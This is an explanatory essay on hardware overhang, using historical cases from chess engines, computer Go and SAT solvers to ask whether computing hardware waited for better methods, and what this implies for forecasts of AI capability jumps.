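# When computer hardware waited for methods: historical cases and what they imply for AI

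## What does it mean for hardware to wait for methods?

A desktop computer sold in 1994 was fast enough to play chess at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but nobody had yet written a program that could do it on that machine. The reverse happened in 1952, when the mathematician Alan Turing had a chess program but no computer that could run it, so he played a game by working out the program's moves on paper.

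Computers become more capable because engineers build faster machines and researchers find better methods, meaning the programs, algorithms and training recipes that the machines run. Hardware and methods don't always improve at the same rate. A *hardware overhang* exists when existing hardware could support much greater capability than current methods achieve with it. The 1994 desktop is an example from Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), an experiment that limited a modern chess program to the amount of searching an old processor could manage.

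People use cases like this in two current arguments about AI. First, some people fear that a single late discovery could make AI capabilities jump, because the machines needed to use it are already installed. Second, some laws apply once a model's training passes a set amount of computation, and this threshold makes sense only as long as computation remains a fair guide to what a model can do.

### Measuring machines

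*Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a program. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of such operations a machine performs per second, so FLOP/s relates to FLOP as speed relates to distance. (For old machines, and for chess programs, authors often use MIPS instead, millions of instructions per second.)

A chip with a maximum speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, left on for the 86,400 seconds of a day, could in principle perform 8.64 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. In practice it performs fewer, because parts of the chip sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. *Utilisation* is the share of the maximum speed that a real program achieves. At 40% utilisation the same day yields about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. In general:

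compute = number of chips × maximum speed per chip × utilisation × time

Modern AI involves two kinds of computation. *Training* creates a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it does well on example data, and *inference* runs the finished model. Running a model once costs far less than training it. For GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) put the compute for training at about $5 million and the cost of using the model at roughly a dollar for 500 pages of text.

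*Price-performance* is how much computing speed a fixed sum of money buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) plots it in the usual way, as FLOP/s per dollar after inflation. According to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI hardware, the price-performance of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling about every 1.7 years. The chips have not become cheaper. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its 2016 launch, but Epoch AI puts its performance at roughly 200 times the older chip's. Ordinary processors (CPUs) improved more slowly over their history. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* lists an estimate that their price-performance doubled every 2.32 years.

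Calculations from list prices can be badly wrong. *Are we in an AI overhang?* estimated that a day of computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $1,000 on the data-centre chips of the time and $25 on a consumer graphics card. The post's author did not believe anyone could get near the lower figure, since GPT-3 would then have appeared much sooner. In historical cases too, if something seems to have been cheap for years and nobody did it, low utilisation is one of the first things to suspect.

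### Measuring methods

*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets people reach the same result with less compute. It is harder to measure than hardware progress because it isn't sold by the unit. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates for AI that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3-fold from the falling price of using language models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It includes only models that anyone may download and run, because competition leaves their sellers little room for profit. The twentyfold spread between estimates is probably due partly to differences in what they measure, so the term needs a careful definition.

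The common unit is the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which an old method's compute would have to grow to match a new method. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* for improvements that developers add after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, both with and without the improvement. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the better score. The gain is C′/C.

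The same division works for any two methods. Suppose an old method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach some result and a new one needs 50. The gain is 1,000/50, or 20. To turn this into time, ask how long a person who kept the old method, and kept spending the same money, would have had to wait for hardware to supply the same factor:

years = doubling time × log₂(gain)

A factor of 20 is about 4.3 doublings. If price-performance doubles every two years, the new method's gain equals 8.6 years of hardware improvement. It equals ten years at the historical CPU rate and about seven and a half at the recent rate for AI chips.

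All of these figures assume a fixed budget, but AI developers' budgets have grown. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 20-fold gain equals less than two years of growth. "Ten years of hardware" therefore means little unless the growth rate is given. Some authors don't convert gains into years and instead multiply the growth in physical compute by the gains from better methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls the product "effective training compute" and estimates that it rises more than tenfold a year from the main phase of training alone.

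A compute-equivalent gain also depends on the task. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained further on human examples and ratings, had a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tests, and none on many others. They worked from other people's published results and often could give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a small model with access to tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. They estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20, but they could not tell how much more.

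A gain measured at one scale may not hold at another. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In the worked example f(1,000) is 20, but f(10) might be 2, or the new method might do worse than the old at that scale. When f changes with C, usually by growing, the new method is a *scale-dependent improvement*. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's gain was 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a more demanding one, which takes more compute to reach.

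### Three meanings of "hardware overhang"

Writers use the term for at least three situations, and an argument that works for one of them may fail for another.

In a *missing-method overhang*, the machine exists and the method does not. This is Hippke's meaning, and the chess case is of this kind.

In a *pause overhang*, hardware accumulates while a law or agreement holds back development. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so developers can immediately train with far more compute than before when it ends.

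In a *many-copies overhang*, a model that took a lot of compute to train can be run in many copies as soon as it exists. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) expects that if something like a language model reaches human-level generality, the hardware that trained it will be able to run millions of copies at once.

These can easily occur separately. A pause overhang doesn't require a missing method, since using the old method with more chips is enough to produce the jump. A many-copies overhang can appear without any delay, even the day after a training run that used every chip the developer could afford.

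The early texts mainly concerned the copies. In October 2010 Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute, and the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg presented *Implications of a software-limited singularity* at a conference in Munich. The paper challenged a forecast that the roboticist Hans Moravec and others had made in various versions. They predicted, roughly, that processing power beyond that of the human brain would be cheap within a few decades and that the software would probably follow within two decades of that, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

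In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk, Sandberg compared two scenarios. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for copies. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving after it is good enough to run such an AI, so the first one will have far more computing power available than it needs. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". It would allow many copies, or faster or bigger versions, immediately. An early arrival should therefore be gradual and a late one abrupt. He took the software bottleneck seriously because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical increase in machine intelligence.

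*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes the same scenario and calls it "computing overhang". Moore's law continues while the algorithms prove "fiendishly difficult", and once they are found, AIs spread across cheap hardware until they outnumber people. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) likewise uses "hardware overhang" for the possibility that, when human-level software appears, there is already enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. A few pages earlier, without using that term, Bostrom considers the case where programmers miss one key insight for a long time, and its discovery then takes AI from below human level to far above it. He also describes a "content overhang", existing material such as the internet that a new system could absorb, and an "algorithm overhang" of improvements designed in advance, which he thought less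 likely.

In these texts, the late method is the cause and the room for copies is the overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) kept that meaning, but usage drifted. In *Taboo "compute overhang"* (March 2023), Stein-Perlman reported asking some friends what the term meant, and the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought this definition was nearly useless. With arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough, so anyone who claims that hardware is sufficient has to specify which methods they assume. This objection is strong against claims about the future but much weaker against claims about the past, because we can examine the method that eventually worked and ask whether it would have run on the machines of ten or twenty years earlier.

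As Hippke points out, creating a neural network takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it, so even a developer at the limit of its budget can run many copies. Sandberg's 2010 assumption that a project barely able to afford its first AI could not run copies is therefore also outdated.

### Four tests for a real wait

Old computers that could have run a later program are easy to find, but they are often weaker evidence than they seem that hardware was waiting for a method. Four tests help in judging such cases. If a case fails any of them, the hardware was waiting at least partly for something else.

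A case passes the *machine test* if a machine existed with enough speed and memory for the later method at realistic utilisation. Hippke left memory constant when slowing the chess program down, and concedes that this may be unrealistic for very old machines. The compute used to create the method counts too. Running a network on a 1990s PC after training it on today's hardware shows only that the PC was fast enough for inference; training on it might have been hopeless. If no sufficient machine existed, the task was waiting for hardware. Moravec's *Intelligent Machines* (1977) describes the computers then used for machine vision as a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at such work, and complains that the gap was leading researchers to misdirect their effort.

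The *access test* asks whether people who wanted the result could get time on the machine. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec judged that the most powerful experimental supercomputers were close to the brain's processing power. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because they cost tens of millions of dollars, physicists needed them for simulations, and human minds were plentiful and cheap. A history based on each year's record-holding supercomputer will therefore include waits that no researcher could have ended, because the machine was not available to them. In other cases, organizations have the money but don't believe in a method enough to spend it. *Are we in an AI overhang?* estimates that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development when GPT-3 appeared. GPT-3's training compute cost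 $5 million. A delay in such conditions can look like a wait for a method when part of the cause is that nobody with the money believes in one yet.

The *inputs test* asks whether data and the other necessary ingredients were available. The same post estimated that a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would need 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, and that the world's 130 million books would supply more than enough. But a book can't be used for training until somebody has digitised it, and less text was available in digital form in earlier years. Bostrom's content overhang depends on the date for the same reason. The test also covers connections between chips, because linking 500,000 of them is a different engineering problem from linking 500.

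The *scale test* asks whether the later method works at the old machine's scale. Sanderson and colleagues' *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls an advance compute-dependent if it helps little, or even does harm, at the starting level of compute but helps a lot at higher levels. Researchers given such a method years early would have tried it, been disappointed and moved on. Compute-dependent advances may be common. An earlier estimate was that methods for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues can account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales.

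*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scales, but suggests that researchers may have developed methods that suit large scales because compute was growing. If compute had stopped growing, the same researchers might have looked for methods that suit small scales, and perhaps found them. Failure on the scale test therefore rules out only the method tested on that machine, and another method that nobody had a reason to look for might still have worked there.

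## How much playing strength was waiting in old machines?

Chess programs have competed for decades under a common rating system, so researchers can run a new program at the speed of an old machine and measure how well it plays. They can also run an old program on a new machine. Both tests suggest that the PCs of the mid-1990s could have played far better than they did. But programmers needed faster hardware to find some of the better methods.

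### How a chess program chooses a move

A traditional chess program searches by listing its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on. Programmers call one move by one player a *ply*, and the branching structure of moves and replies a *tree*. The program then evaluates the position at the end of each line by giving it a score, for example by counting the pieces and checking the safety of the kings. Finally, it works backwards from the scores using a procedure called minimax. It chooses the move with the highest score at its own turns and assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program.

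The number of possible lines of play grows exponentially with search depth. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves per turn, which has 10,000 lines of play after four plies and a million after six. Chess has closer to 40 moves per turn, so ten plies produce about 10¹⁶ lines.

*Alpha-beta search* finds the same move as minimax while examining far fewer positions. Suppose a program has calculated that move A leaves it at least a pawn ahead. It then examines move B and finds that the opponent's first reply equalises. B can't be better than equal, so the program rejects it without examining the other replies. The saving depends on trying good moves early. In the best case, the number of positions falls to roughly its square root (Plaat 2026, *Learning to Play*), so a ten-ply chess search examines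 about 10⁸ positions instead of 10¹⁶. The same compute can therefore search about twice as deep.

Later methods save more work but can miss good moves. In *null-move pruning*, the program tests what happens if it passes its turn. If its position is still very good after the opponent's free move, it assumes that some real move would be good too and stops searching that position. With *late move reductions*, the program sorts its moves from most to least promising and searches the later ones less deeply. In *Hardware vs Software* (2008), a thread on the TalkChess forum, CRoberson put the effective number of moves per ply at 40 for plain minimax, 6 with alpha-beta, 4 for programs of the early 1990s and 2 by 2008. Over a 20-ply search, going from 4 to 2 cuts the work about a million-fold. Uri Blass objected in the same thread that this doesn't measure strength, because a program that skips more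 moves plays worse at the same depth.

Strength is measured in Elo points. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw as half a point, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 76%, and a player with a 400-point lead has one of 91%. Thompson and colleagues collected chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times the compute was associated with 242 more Elo points, or an expected score of about 80% against the slower program. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that when every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the odds of winning grow as a power of compute. Here, ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about four.

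### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a 30-processor IBM supercomputer that controlled 480 chips designed only for chess. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, so together they could in principle search about a billion. In the longer searches of the match, the machine averaged 126 million per second, about an eighth of that. In three minutes it typically examined every line to a depth of about 12 plies, and followed forcing lines further. An earlier version with 216 chips had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. The team then more than doubled the number of chips, but spent most of its time between the matches on the evaluation, which scored positions on over 8,000 features.

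Deep Blue's match win in 1997 shows roughly what level the hardware and methods of that year could reach together. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* notes that winning one short match doesn't establish that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

Some of the better methods already existed. Campbell and colleagues knew about null-move pruning, but the early research had not convinced them that it was worth building into the chips. They could not change a chip's search after manufacture, so fixing a mistake would have meant making new chips. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, thought that a redesigned chip searching 30 million positions per second might let a desktop PC defeat the world champion. Hippke asked whether the PC needed a special chip at all.

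### A new program at old speeds

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke tested Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess program that evaluates positions by hand-written rules rather than a neural network. It played about 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and older programs with known ratings. Hippke slowed Stockfish by limiting how many positions it could search, then used old benchmarks to convert each limit into a processor speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and a year. Stockfish fell to 2850 points, the rating Hippke used for Kasparov, at 68 MIPS, close to the roughly 70 MIPS of a 100 MHz 486 chip from 1994. Stockfish's lead over the PC programs of the day was at most slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The lead was smaller on the slower 386 machines.

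Hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) and published the steps. A public rating list gave Stockfish 8 a rating of 3302 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon processor, with 15 minutes for 40 moves, or 22.5 seconds per move. The Athlon searched 777,000 positions per second, so 3302 points corresponded to 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke then played this version against a copy with half the time, estimated the gap in points from the results, halved the time again, and continued for twelve halvings. These are some of the results:

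| Positions searched per move | Rating | Points lost in the latest halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

A modern chess program can reach Kasparov's level by searching somewhere between 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move. At its average speed, Deep Blue searched about 23 billion in three minutes, more than 100,000 times as many. This ratio is only rough, because programs count positions differently.

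This time Hippke dated the result using Stockfish's measured speed on old processors instead of MIPS. Stockfish searched 1,000 positions per second on a 1989 386, 6,200 on a 1995 Pentium and 127,000 on a 1999 Pentium III. According to the new graph, it would have reached Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, while ordinary PC programs reached that level only in about 2006. The gap was now about ten years at most, whereas Hippke later read the old graph as showing a gap closer to 15.

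The 1997 date looks conservative. At 22.5 seconds per move, the 1995 Pentium would have searched about 140,000 positions, which corresponds to nearly 2980 points in the table. Hippke warns that the match between speeds and years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few, easily enough to move the date by several years. A good home computer probably became fast enough sometime in the mid-1990s, about a decade before the program was available.

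### An old program on new hardware

A new program may beat an old one partly because its programmers designed it for bigger machines. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered up to $10,000 for experiments that would separate these effects in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He proposed two matches. In one, the new program plays the old program on the old program's hardware, and the experimenter finds how little compute it needs to win. In the other, the old program gets more and more modern compute until it catches up. The first match measures improvement at the task the old programmers were working on, and the second also includes adaptation to large machines. (Researchers have made the same exchange with programs that solve logic problems.)

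Hippke tried the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), first with Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s. Rebel lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, so Hippke could not measure the gap. Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same years, good home processors became only about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. Eight times the compute gave Stockfish 3 another 189 rating points. The gap between the versions was 379 points on a rating list with many programs, and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions of Stockfish play each other. Since 189 is 50% of 379 and 30% of 631, Hippke concluded that 30–50% of the progress came from compute and 50–70% from methods.

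This calculation probably understates the contribution of methods. The 379 points separate the two versions on equal hardware, so they are due to methods alone, and the 189 points from faster hardware are additional. Methods then supplied 379 of 568 points, or two-thirds. The compute figures agree fairly well. A factor of 32 is five doublings and a factor of 8 is three, so methods supplied five of the eight doublings.

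Thompson and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, but Hippke's exchange is better evidence on this point because it changes one thing at a time. In Thompson and colleagues' data, differences in compute explain 88% of the variation in chess programs' strength. Better programs and faster machines arrived in the same years, however, so comparing strength with compute alone attributes much of the programmers' work to the machines.

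### How far to trust the old-machine result

Hippke's decision to hold memory constant makes little difference. Changing the memory available for storing positions shifts the engine's rating by only a few points, according to Hippke's 2021 post, and Stockfish's usual 128 megabytes was possible, though uncommon, on machines of the 486 era. Libraries of opening moves also have little effect. Databases of solved endgames add about 50 points, but the largest take up 140 terabytes.

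Games between versions of one program inflate rating gaps, which affects the two tests differently. In the old-machine test, Hippke started from a rating of 3302 and subtracted the points lost at each halving of compute. If games between copies exaggerate those losses, the slowed program was stronger than its rating in the table and would have needed even less compute to reach Kasparov's level. The effect of time limits is harder to assess, because Hippke ran the match between Stockfish 3 and 13 only at 30 seconds per game or less and assumed that the result would hold for longer games.

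The comparison with Kasparov is the weakest part of the estimate. Computer rating lists come from games between computers, and Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, argued in the 2008 thread that ratings from separate groups of players can't be compared. Kasparov's rating at the time of the match is also uncertain. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives 2795, not 2850. That difference changes the compute required by only about a fifth, but an error of 200 points in matching the computer and human scales would matter much more. The comparison with PC programs of the 1990s and 2000s doesn't depend on Kasparov's rating.

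Programmers also tune each program to the machines they have. Stockfish's developers test their changes in very fast games that still involve a few million positions per move, and Hippke believed that nobody tuned it for less. A team trying to write the best program for a 486 would probably do better than Stockfish 8 did. Stockfish 3, run at 32 times its normal compute, was likewise outside the range its developers had tuned it for.

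The most serious objection is that although a 486 was fast enough to run something like Stockfish 8, it was much too slow to develop it on. A small change to a chess program may be worth only a few rating points, and detecting that takes thousands of games. Hyatt wrote in 2008 that two computer clusters let him judge a change accurately within an hour. No programmer with a single 486 could have worked that way.

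Neural networks make this problem worse. Since version 12, released in 2020, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network that its developers train in advance on many positions. This doesn't affect the old-machine result, because Stockfish 8 had no network. But Stockfish 13 had one, so part of its 32-fold advantage came from training that would have been impractical on old machines. Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a larger network. On a 200 MHz Pentium it reached a rating of about 3000, which Stockfish 8 reached with about half as much compute.

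### The programmers' dispute

Computer-chess programmers have argued about this since well before Hippke's experiments. In the 2008 thread, Hyatt gave hardware most of the credit and challenged the others to name important techniques invented since 1995. He accepted that most people would name null-move pruning and late move reductions, but said he had switched off several other techniques in Crafty and lost very little. Don Dailey, later known for the program Komodo, agreed. He bet that a programmer who went back in time with modern knowledge would gain no more than the equivalent of a couple of years of hardware progress, because the new pruning methods needed deep searches to be useful.

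Blass replied that these methods worked even in very fast games, so they should also work in slow games on old machines. He also cited matches in which the program Rybka 3, on a single 1.2 GHz processor, scored 20–19 and 20–20 against strong rivals running on four 2.4 GHz cores. Hippke's results support Blass for machines of the mid-1990s, but lend some support to Dailey for much older machines, where Stockfish's lead shrank.

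By 2010 Dailey had come to think that methods had contributed about as much as hardware. In *harware vs software advances* (2010), he and Hyatt disagreed even about how much faster hardware had become since 1995. Hyatt divided Crafty's speed in 2010, about 27 million positions per second on eight cores, by its 30,000 on a 1995 Pentium, and got roughly 1,000. Dailey compared the speed of one old program on old and new processors and got 100, or perhaps 200 if the program suited the new chip badly. Most of the difference between their estimates came from the number of cores, since Hyatt's figure for a single core was about 167. A program needs special code to divide its search among several cores, and Dailey counted that code as a software advance. Hyatt didn't count it as an advance since 1995, because he had been writing such code since 1978.

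Later matches favoured newer software over faster hardware. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, ran a then-current program on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading program of 2006, on a desktop about 50 times faster. The phone won 5–1, but the match had only six games, and readers objected that a 2006 program could not use a new processor efficiently. In *The future of computer chess* (2025), a contributor called syzygy cited a more extreme result. A 2020 version of Stockfish, from before it used a neural network, had decisively beaten Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, on the same hardware, even though Fruit was given 1,000 times as much time.

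Christopher Whittington countered that large memories and fast machines had made the new methods possible. syzygy answered that this Stockfish would run perfectly well on a 2005 computer, but agreed that hardware had helped in another way, through the internet and the ability to test changes in huge numbers of fast games. By this stage they were largely answering different questions. syzygy was right that a 2005 machine could have run the program, but Whittington had a case that programmers could not have discovered the new methods with one.

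The compute gain from better chess methods also depends on the level of play, so the 1,000-fold handicap doesn't imply a 1,000-fold gain at every level. At high speeds, each doubling of compute adds few points, so an old program needs an enormous amount of extra compute to close even a moderate gap. At lower levels, a doubling adds far more.

### Ten years of waiting and no jump

Chess ratings did not rise suddenly when programmers found methods that made programs stronger on existing PCs. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best rating each year on the Swedish computer-chess list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of normal progress. The largest it noted was worth four years, in 2008, when the Swedish testers introduced faster hardware at the same time as Rybka 3. Over a longer period, *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012)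 describes ratings rising in a strikingly straight line, from about 1500 points in the mid-1960s to an estimated 3200 in 2011.

The overhang in chess consisted of many separate improvements, which programmers found a few at a time. One commenter on Christiano's post suspected that this makes chess a misleading example, because people study chess for its long, regular records, and a problem solved by a single discovery would not have left such records.

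### Go

Go is a useful comparison because its programmers lacked something more basic, a way to evaluate positions. After one move by each player there are 400 possible positions in chess and more than 130,000 in Go, so searching every line soon becomes hopeless. Evaluation was an even bigger obstacle because all Go stones are alike and a stone's value depends on its surroundings. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) describes how developers struggled to find any reasonable way to express a Go position in numbers. If a program can't tell good positions from bad ones, a faster computer helps it little.

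Random games offered a way around this. In 1990 Bruce Abramson proposed valuing a position by the average result of random play from it, and tried the idea on a small version of the board game Othello. *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) applied the approach to Go, along with a method from physics called simulated annealing. Brügmann's program chose its moves by playing many almost random games to the end, and needed very little knowledge of Go. By Plaat's account, little happened for the next ten years.

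Bouzy and Helmstetter returned to the idea in *Monte-Carlo Go Developments* (2003) and wrote that growing computer power now made it usable for Go. This suggests that the method had needed faster hardware, but powerful machines were already running similar simulations for backgammon in the 1990s. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (reposted in 2025), Tesauro and Galperin reported that simulating games on IBM's SP1 and SP2 parallel supercomputers cut their programs' error rates, in some cases by a factor of five or more. Go researchers may not have had access to such machines.

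They also lacked part of the method. The early programs played random games only from the positions immediately after each candidate move, and the results were not very good. In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced *Monte Carlo tree search*, which adds a growing tree. The program repeats four steps, typically thousands of times per move. It follows the most interesting moves down the tree, adds a new position at the end, plays a random game from there, and records the result at every position it passed through. To decide which move is most interesting, many programs use a rule called UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the same year:

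UCT = w/n + C × √(ln N / n)

Here w is the number of wins for the move, n the number of times the program has tried it, N the number of visits to the position before it, and C a constant that the programmer chooses. Suppose move A has won 6 games out of 10 and move B 2 out of 4, with N = 14 and C = 1. A scores 0.60 + 0.51 = 1.11 and B scores 0.50 + 0.81 = 1.31. The program tries B next, despite its lower win rate, because it has tried B fewer times. As the counts grow, the second term shrinks and the program concentrates on the moves with higher win rates.

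The new Go programs improved quickly. Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan for strong amateurs. GNU Go, which relied on hand-written knowledge, played at about 10 kyu. Plaat reports that the new programs reached 2 to 3 dan within a few years. *Computer Go* records that the program Zen reached 5 dan on an online server in 2011, using 26 cores, and beat the professional Masaki Takemiya with a five-stone handicap in 2012. Progress then stalled at around 4 to 5 dan. The method did not transfer well to chess, where *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) found plain UCT uncompetitive.

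A rough estimate suggests that Monte Carlo tree search could have achieved much of its gain in Go on a 1993 PC. At the historical rate of CPU improvement, a PC of 2006 was about 50 times as fast as one of 1993 at the same price. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 246 points in Go, so a program would have been about 400 points weaker on the 1993 PC, or four ranks at the usual 100 points per rank. The full rise from 10 kyu to 2 or 3 dan was 11 or 12 ranks. The estimate could easily be wrong, because the averages are mostly noise when there are too few random games, and the best later programs ran on many cores.

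Computer Go, unlike computer chess, advanced abruptly twice. The second advance came when DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks, which had learned to suggest moves and judge positions, to Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. According to Plaat, experts had thought that even grandmaster level was at least ten years away.

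The second advance needed new machines as well as new methods. Plaat recalls that students had repeatedly tried neural networks in game programs and found them too slow and inaccurate, until graphics chips (GPUs) made them practical. Thompson and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power in its match against Lee as Deep Blue had used for chess. Much of that power was unnecessary once somebody had trained a good network. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, a later program, needs only one processor core and one simulation per move to play at 5 dan on an online server, a rank older programs could not reach even on large clusters. The commenter thought it implausible that anyone could have trained such a network on the processors of twenty years earlier.

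## Did solvers and factoring programs gain more from methods or machines?

*Solvers* are general-purpose programs that take a problem in a standard form and search for a solution. Airlines use them to assign crews, and chip makers use them to check circuits. Enough old solvers and test problems survive for researchers to run old and new software on both old and new machines, as they did in chess. For one large class of problems, twenty years of better methods contributed slightly more than twenty years of better machines. In other cases, the machines and the mathematics both existed, but nobody had yet written a program that combined them.

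### Twenty years of logic solvers

A *satisfiability* problem, or SAT, asks whether a set of yes-or-no variables can take values that obey every rule on a list. Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Bea and Carl:

- Ann or Bea must come.
- If Ann and Bea both come, Carl must come, because he is their driver.
- If Ann and Bea both come, Carl can't come, because there are only two chairs.

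Inviting Ann alone obeys all three rules. Three guests allow only eight combinations, but each extra guest doubles the number, so 100 guests allow about 10³⁰.

In the early 1990s the leading solvers worked by backtracking. They guessed a value for one variable, worked out what the rules then forced, and guessed again. When they reached a contradiction, they reversed their latest guess. Suppose a solver guesses that Ann comes, makes guesses about 20 guests who have nothing to do with her, and then guesses that Bea comes. The rules now require Carl both to come and to stay away, so the solver reverses its guess about Bea. If it later has to change one of the other 20 guesses, it may guess again that Bea comes and reach the same contradiction. This could happen 2²⁰ times, or about a million.

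*Clause learning* prevents the repetition. After a contradiction, the solver identifies which guesses caused it and adds a new rule (a "clause"), in this case that Ann and Bea can't both come. It then jumps back to the guess about Ann, where the new rule excludes Bea whatever the other 20 guests do.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested old solvers on a new computer against new solvers on an old one. The three old solvers, from 1996 to 2003, ran on a 2019 computer with a 2.6 GHz Xeon processor. The three new solvers, from 2016 to 2019, ran on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. For comparison, the researchers also ran the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one.

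| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| Average of the older three | | 53 | 80 |
| Average of the newer three | | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old machine solved 94 problems on average, while old solvers on the new machine solved 80. But the two groups tie at 124 if a problem counts as solved when at least one solver in the group solved it.

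New hardware and new methods together produced a much larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. From a baseline of 53 solved problems, new hardware alone added 27 and new methods alone added 41, but the combination added 138. The time limit of 900 seconds, or 15 minutes, probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a problem would take an old solver 100 hours on the old machine, the new machine is 20 times as fast, and the new method needs a fiftieth of the steps. The new machine alone cuts the time to five hours and the new method alone cuts it to two, both still over the limit. Together they cut it to six minutes, so the problem counts as solved. A test that counts solved problems can therefore show a large combined gain even if neither improvement makes the other more effective.

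Some new solvers do seem to rely on new hardware, however. MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition and solved the most problems on the new machine, but on the old one it solved 29 fewer than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that its data structures and heavy tuning for modern processors were responsible. By contrast, twenty years of faster hardware let Grasp solve only three more problems.

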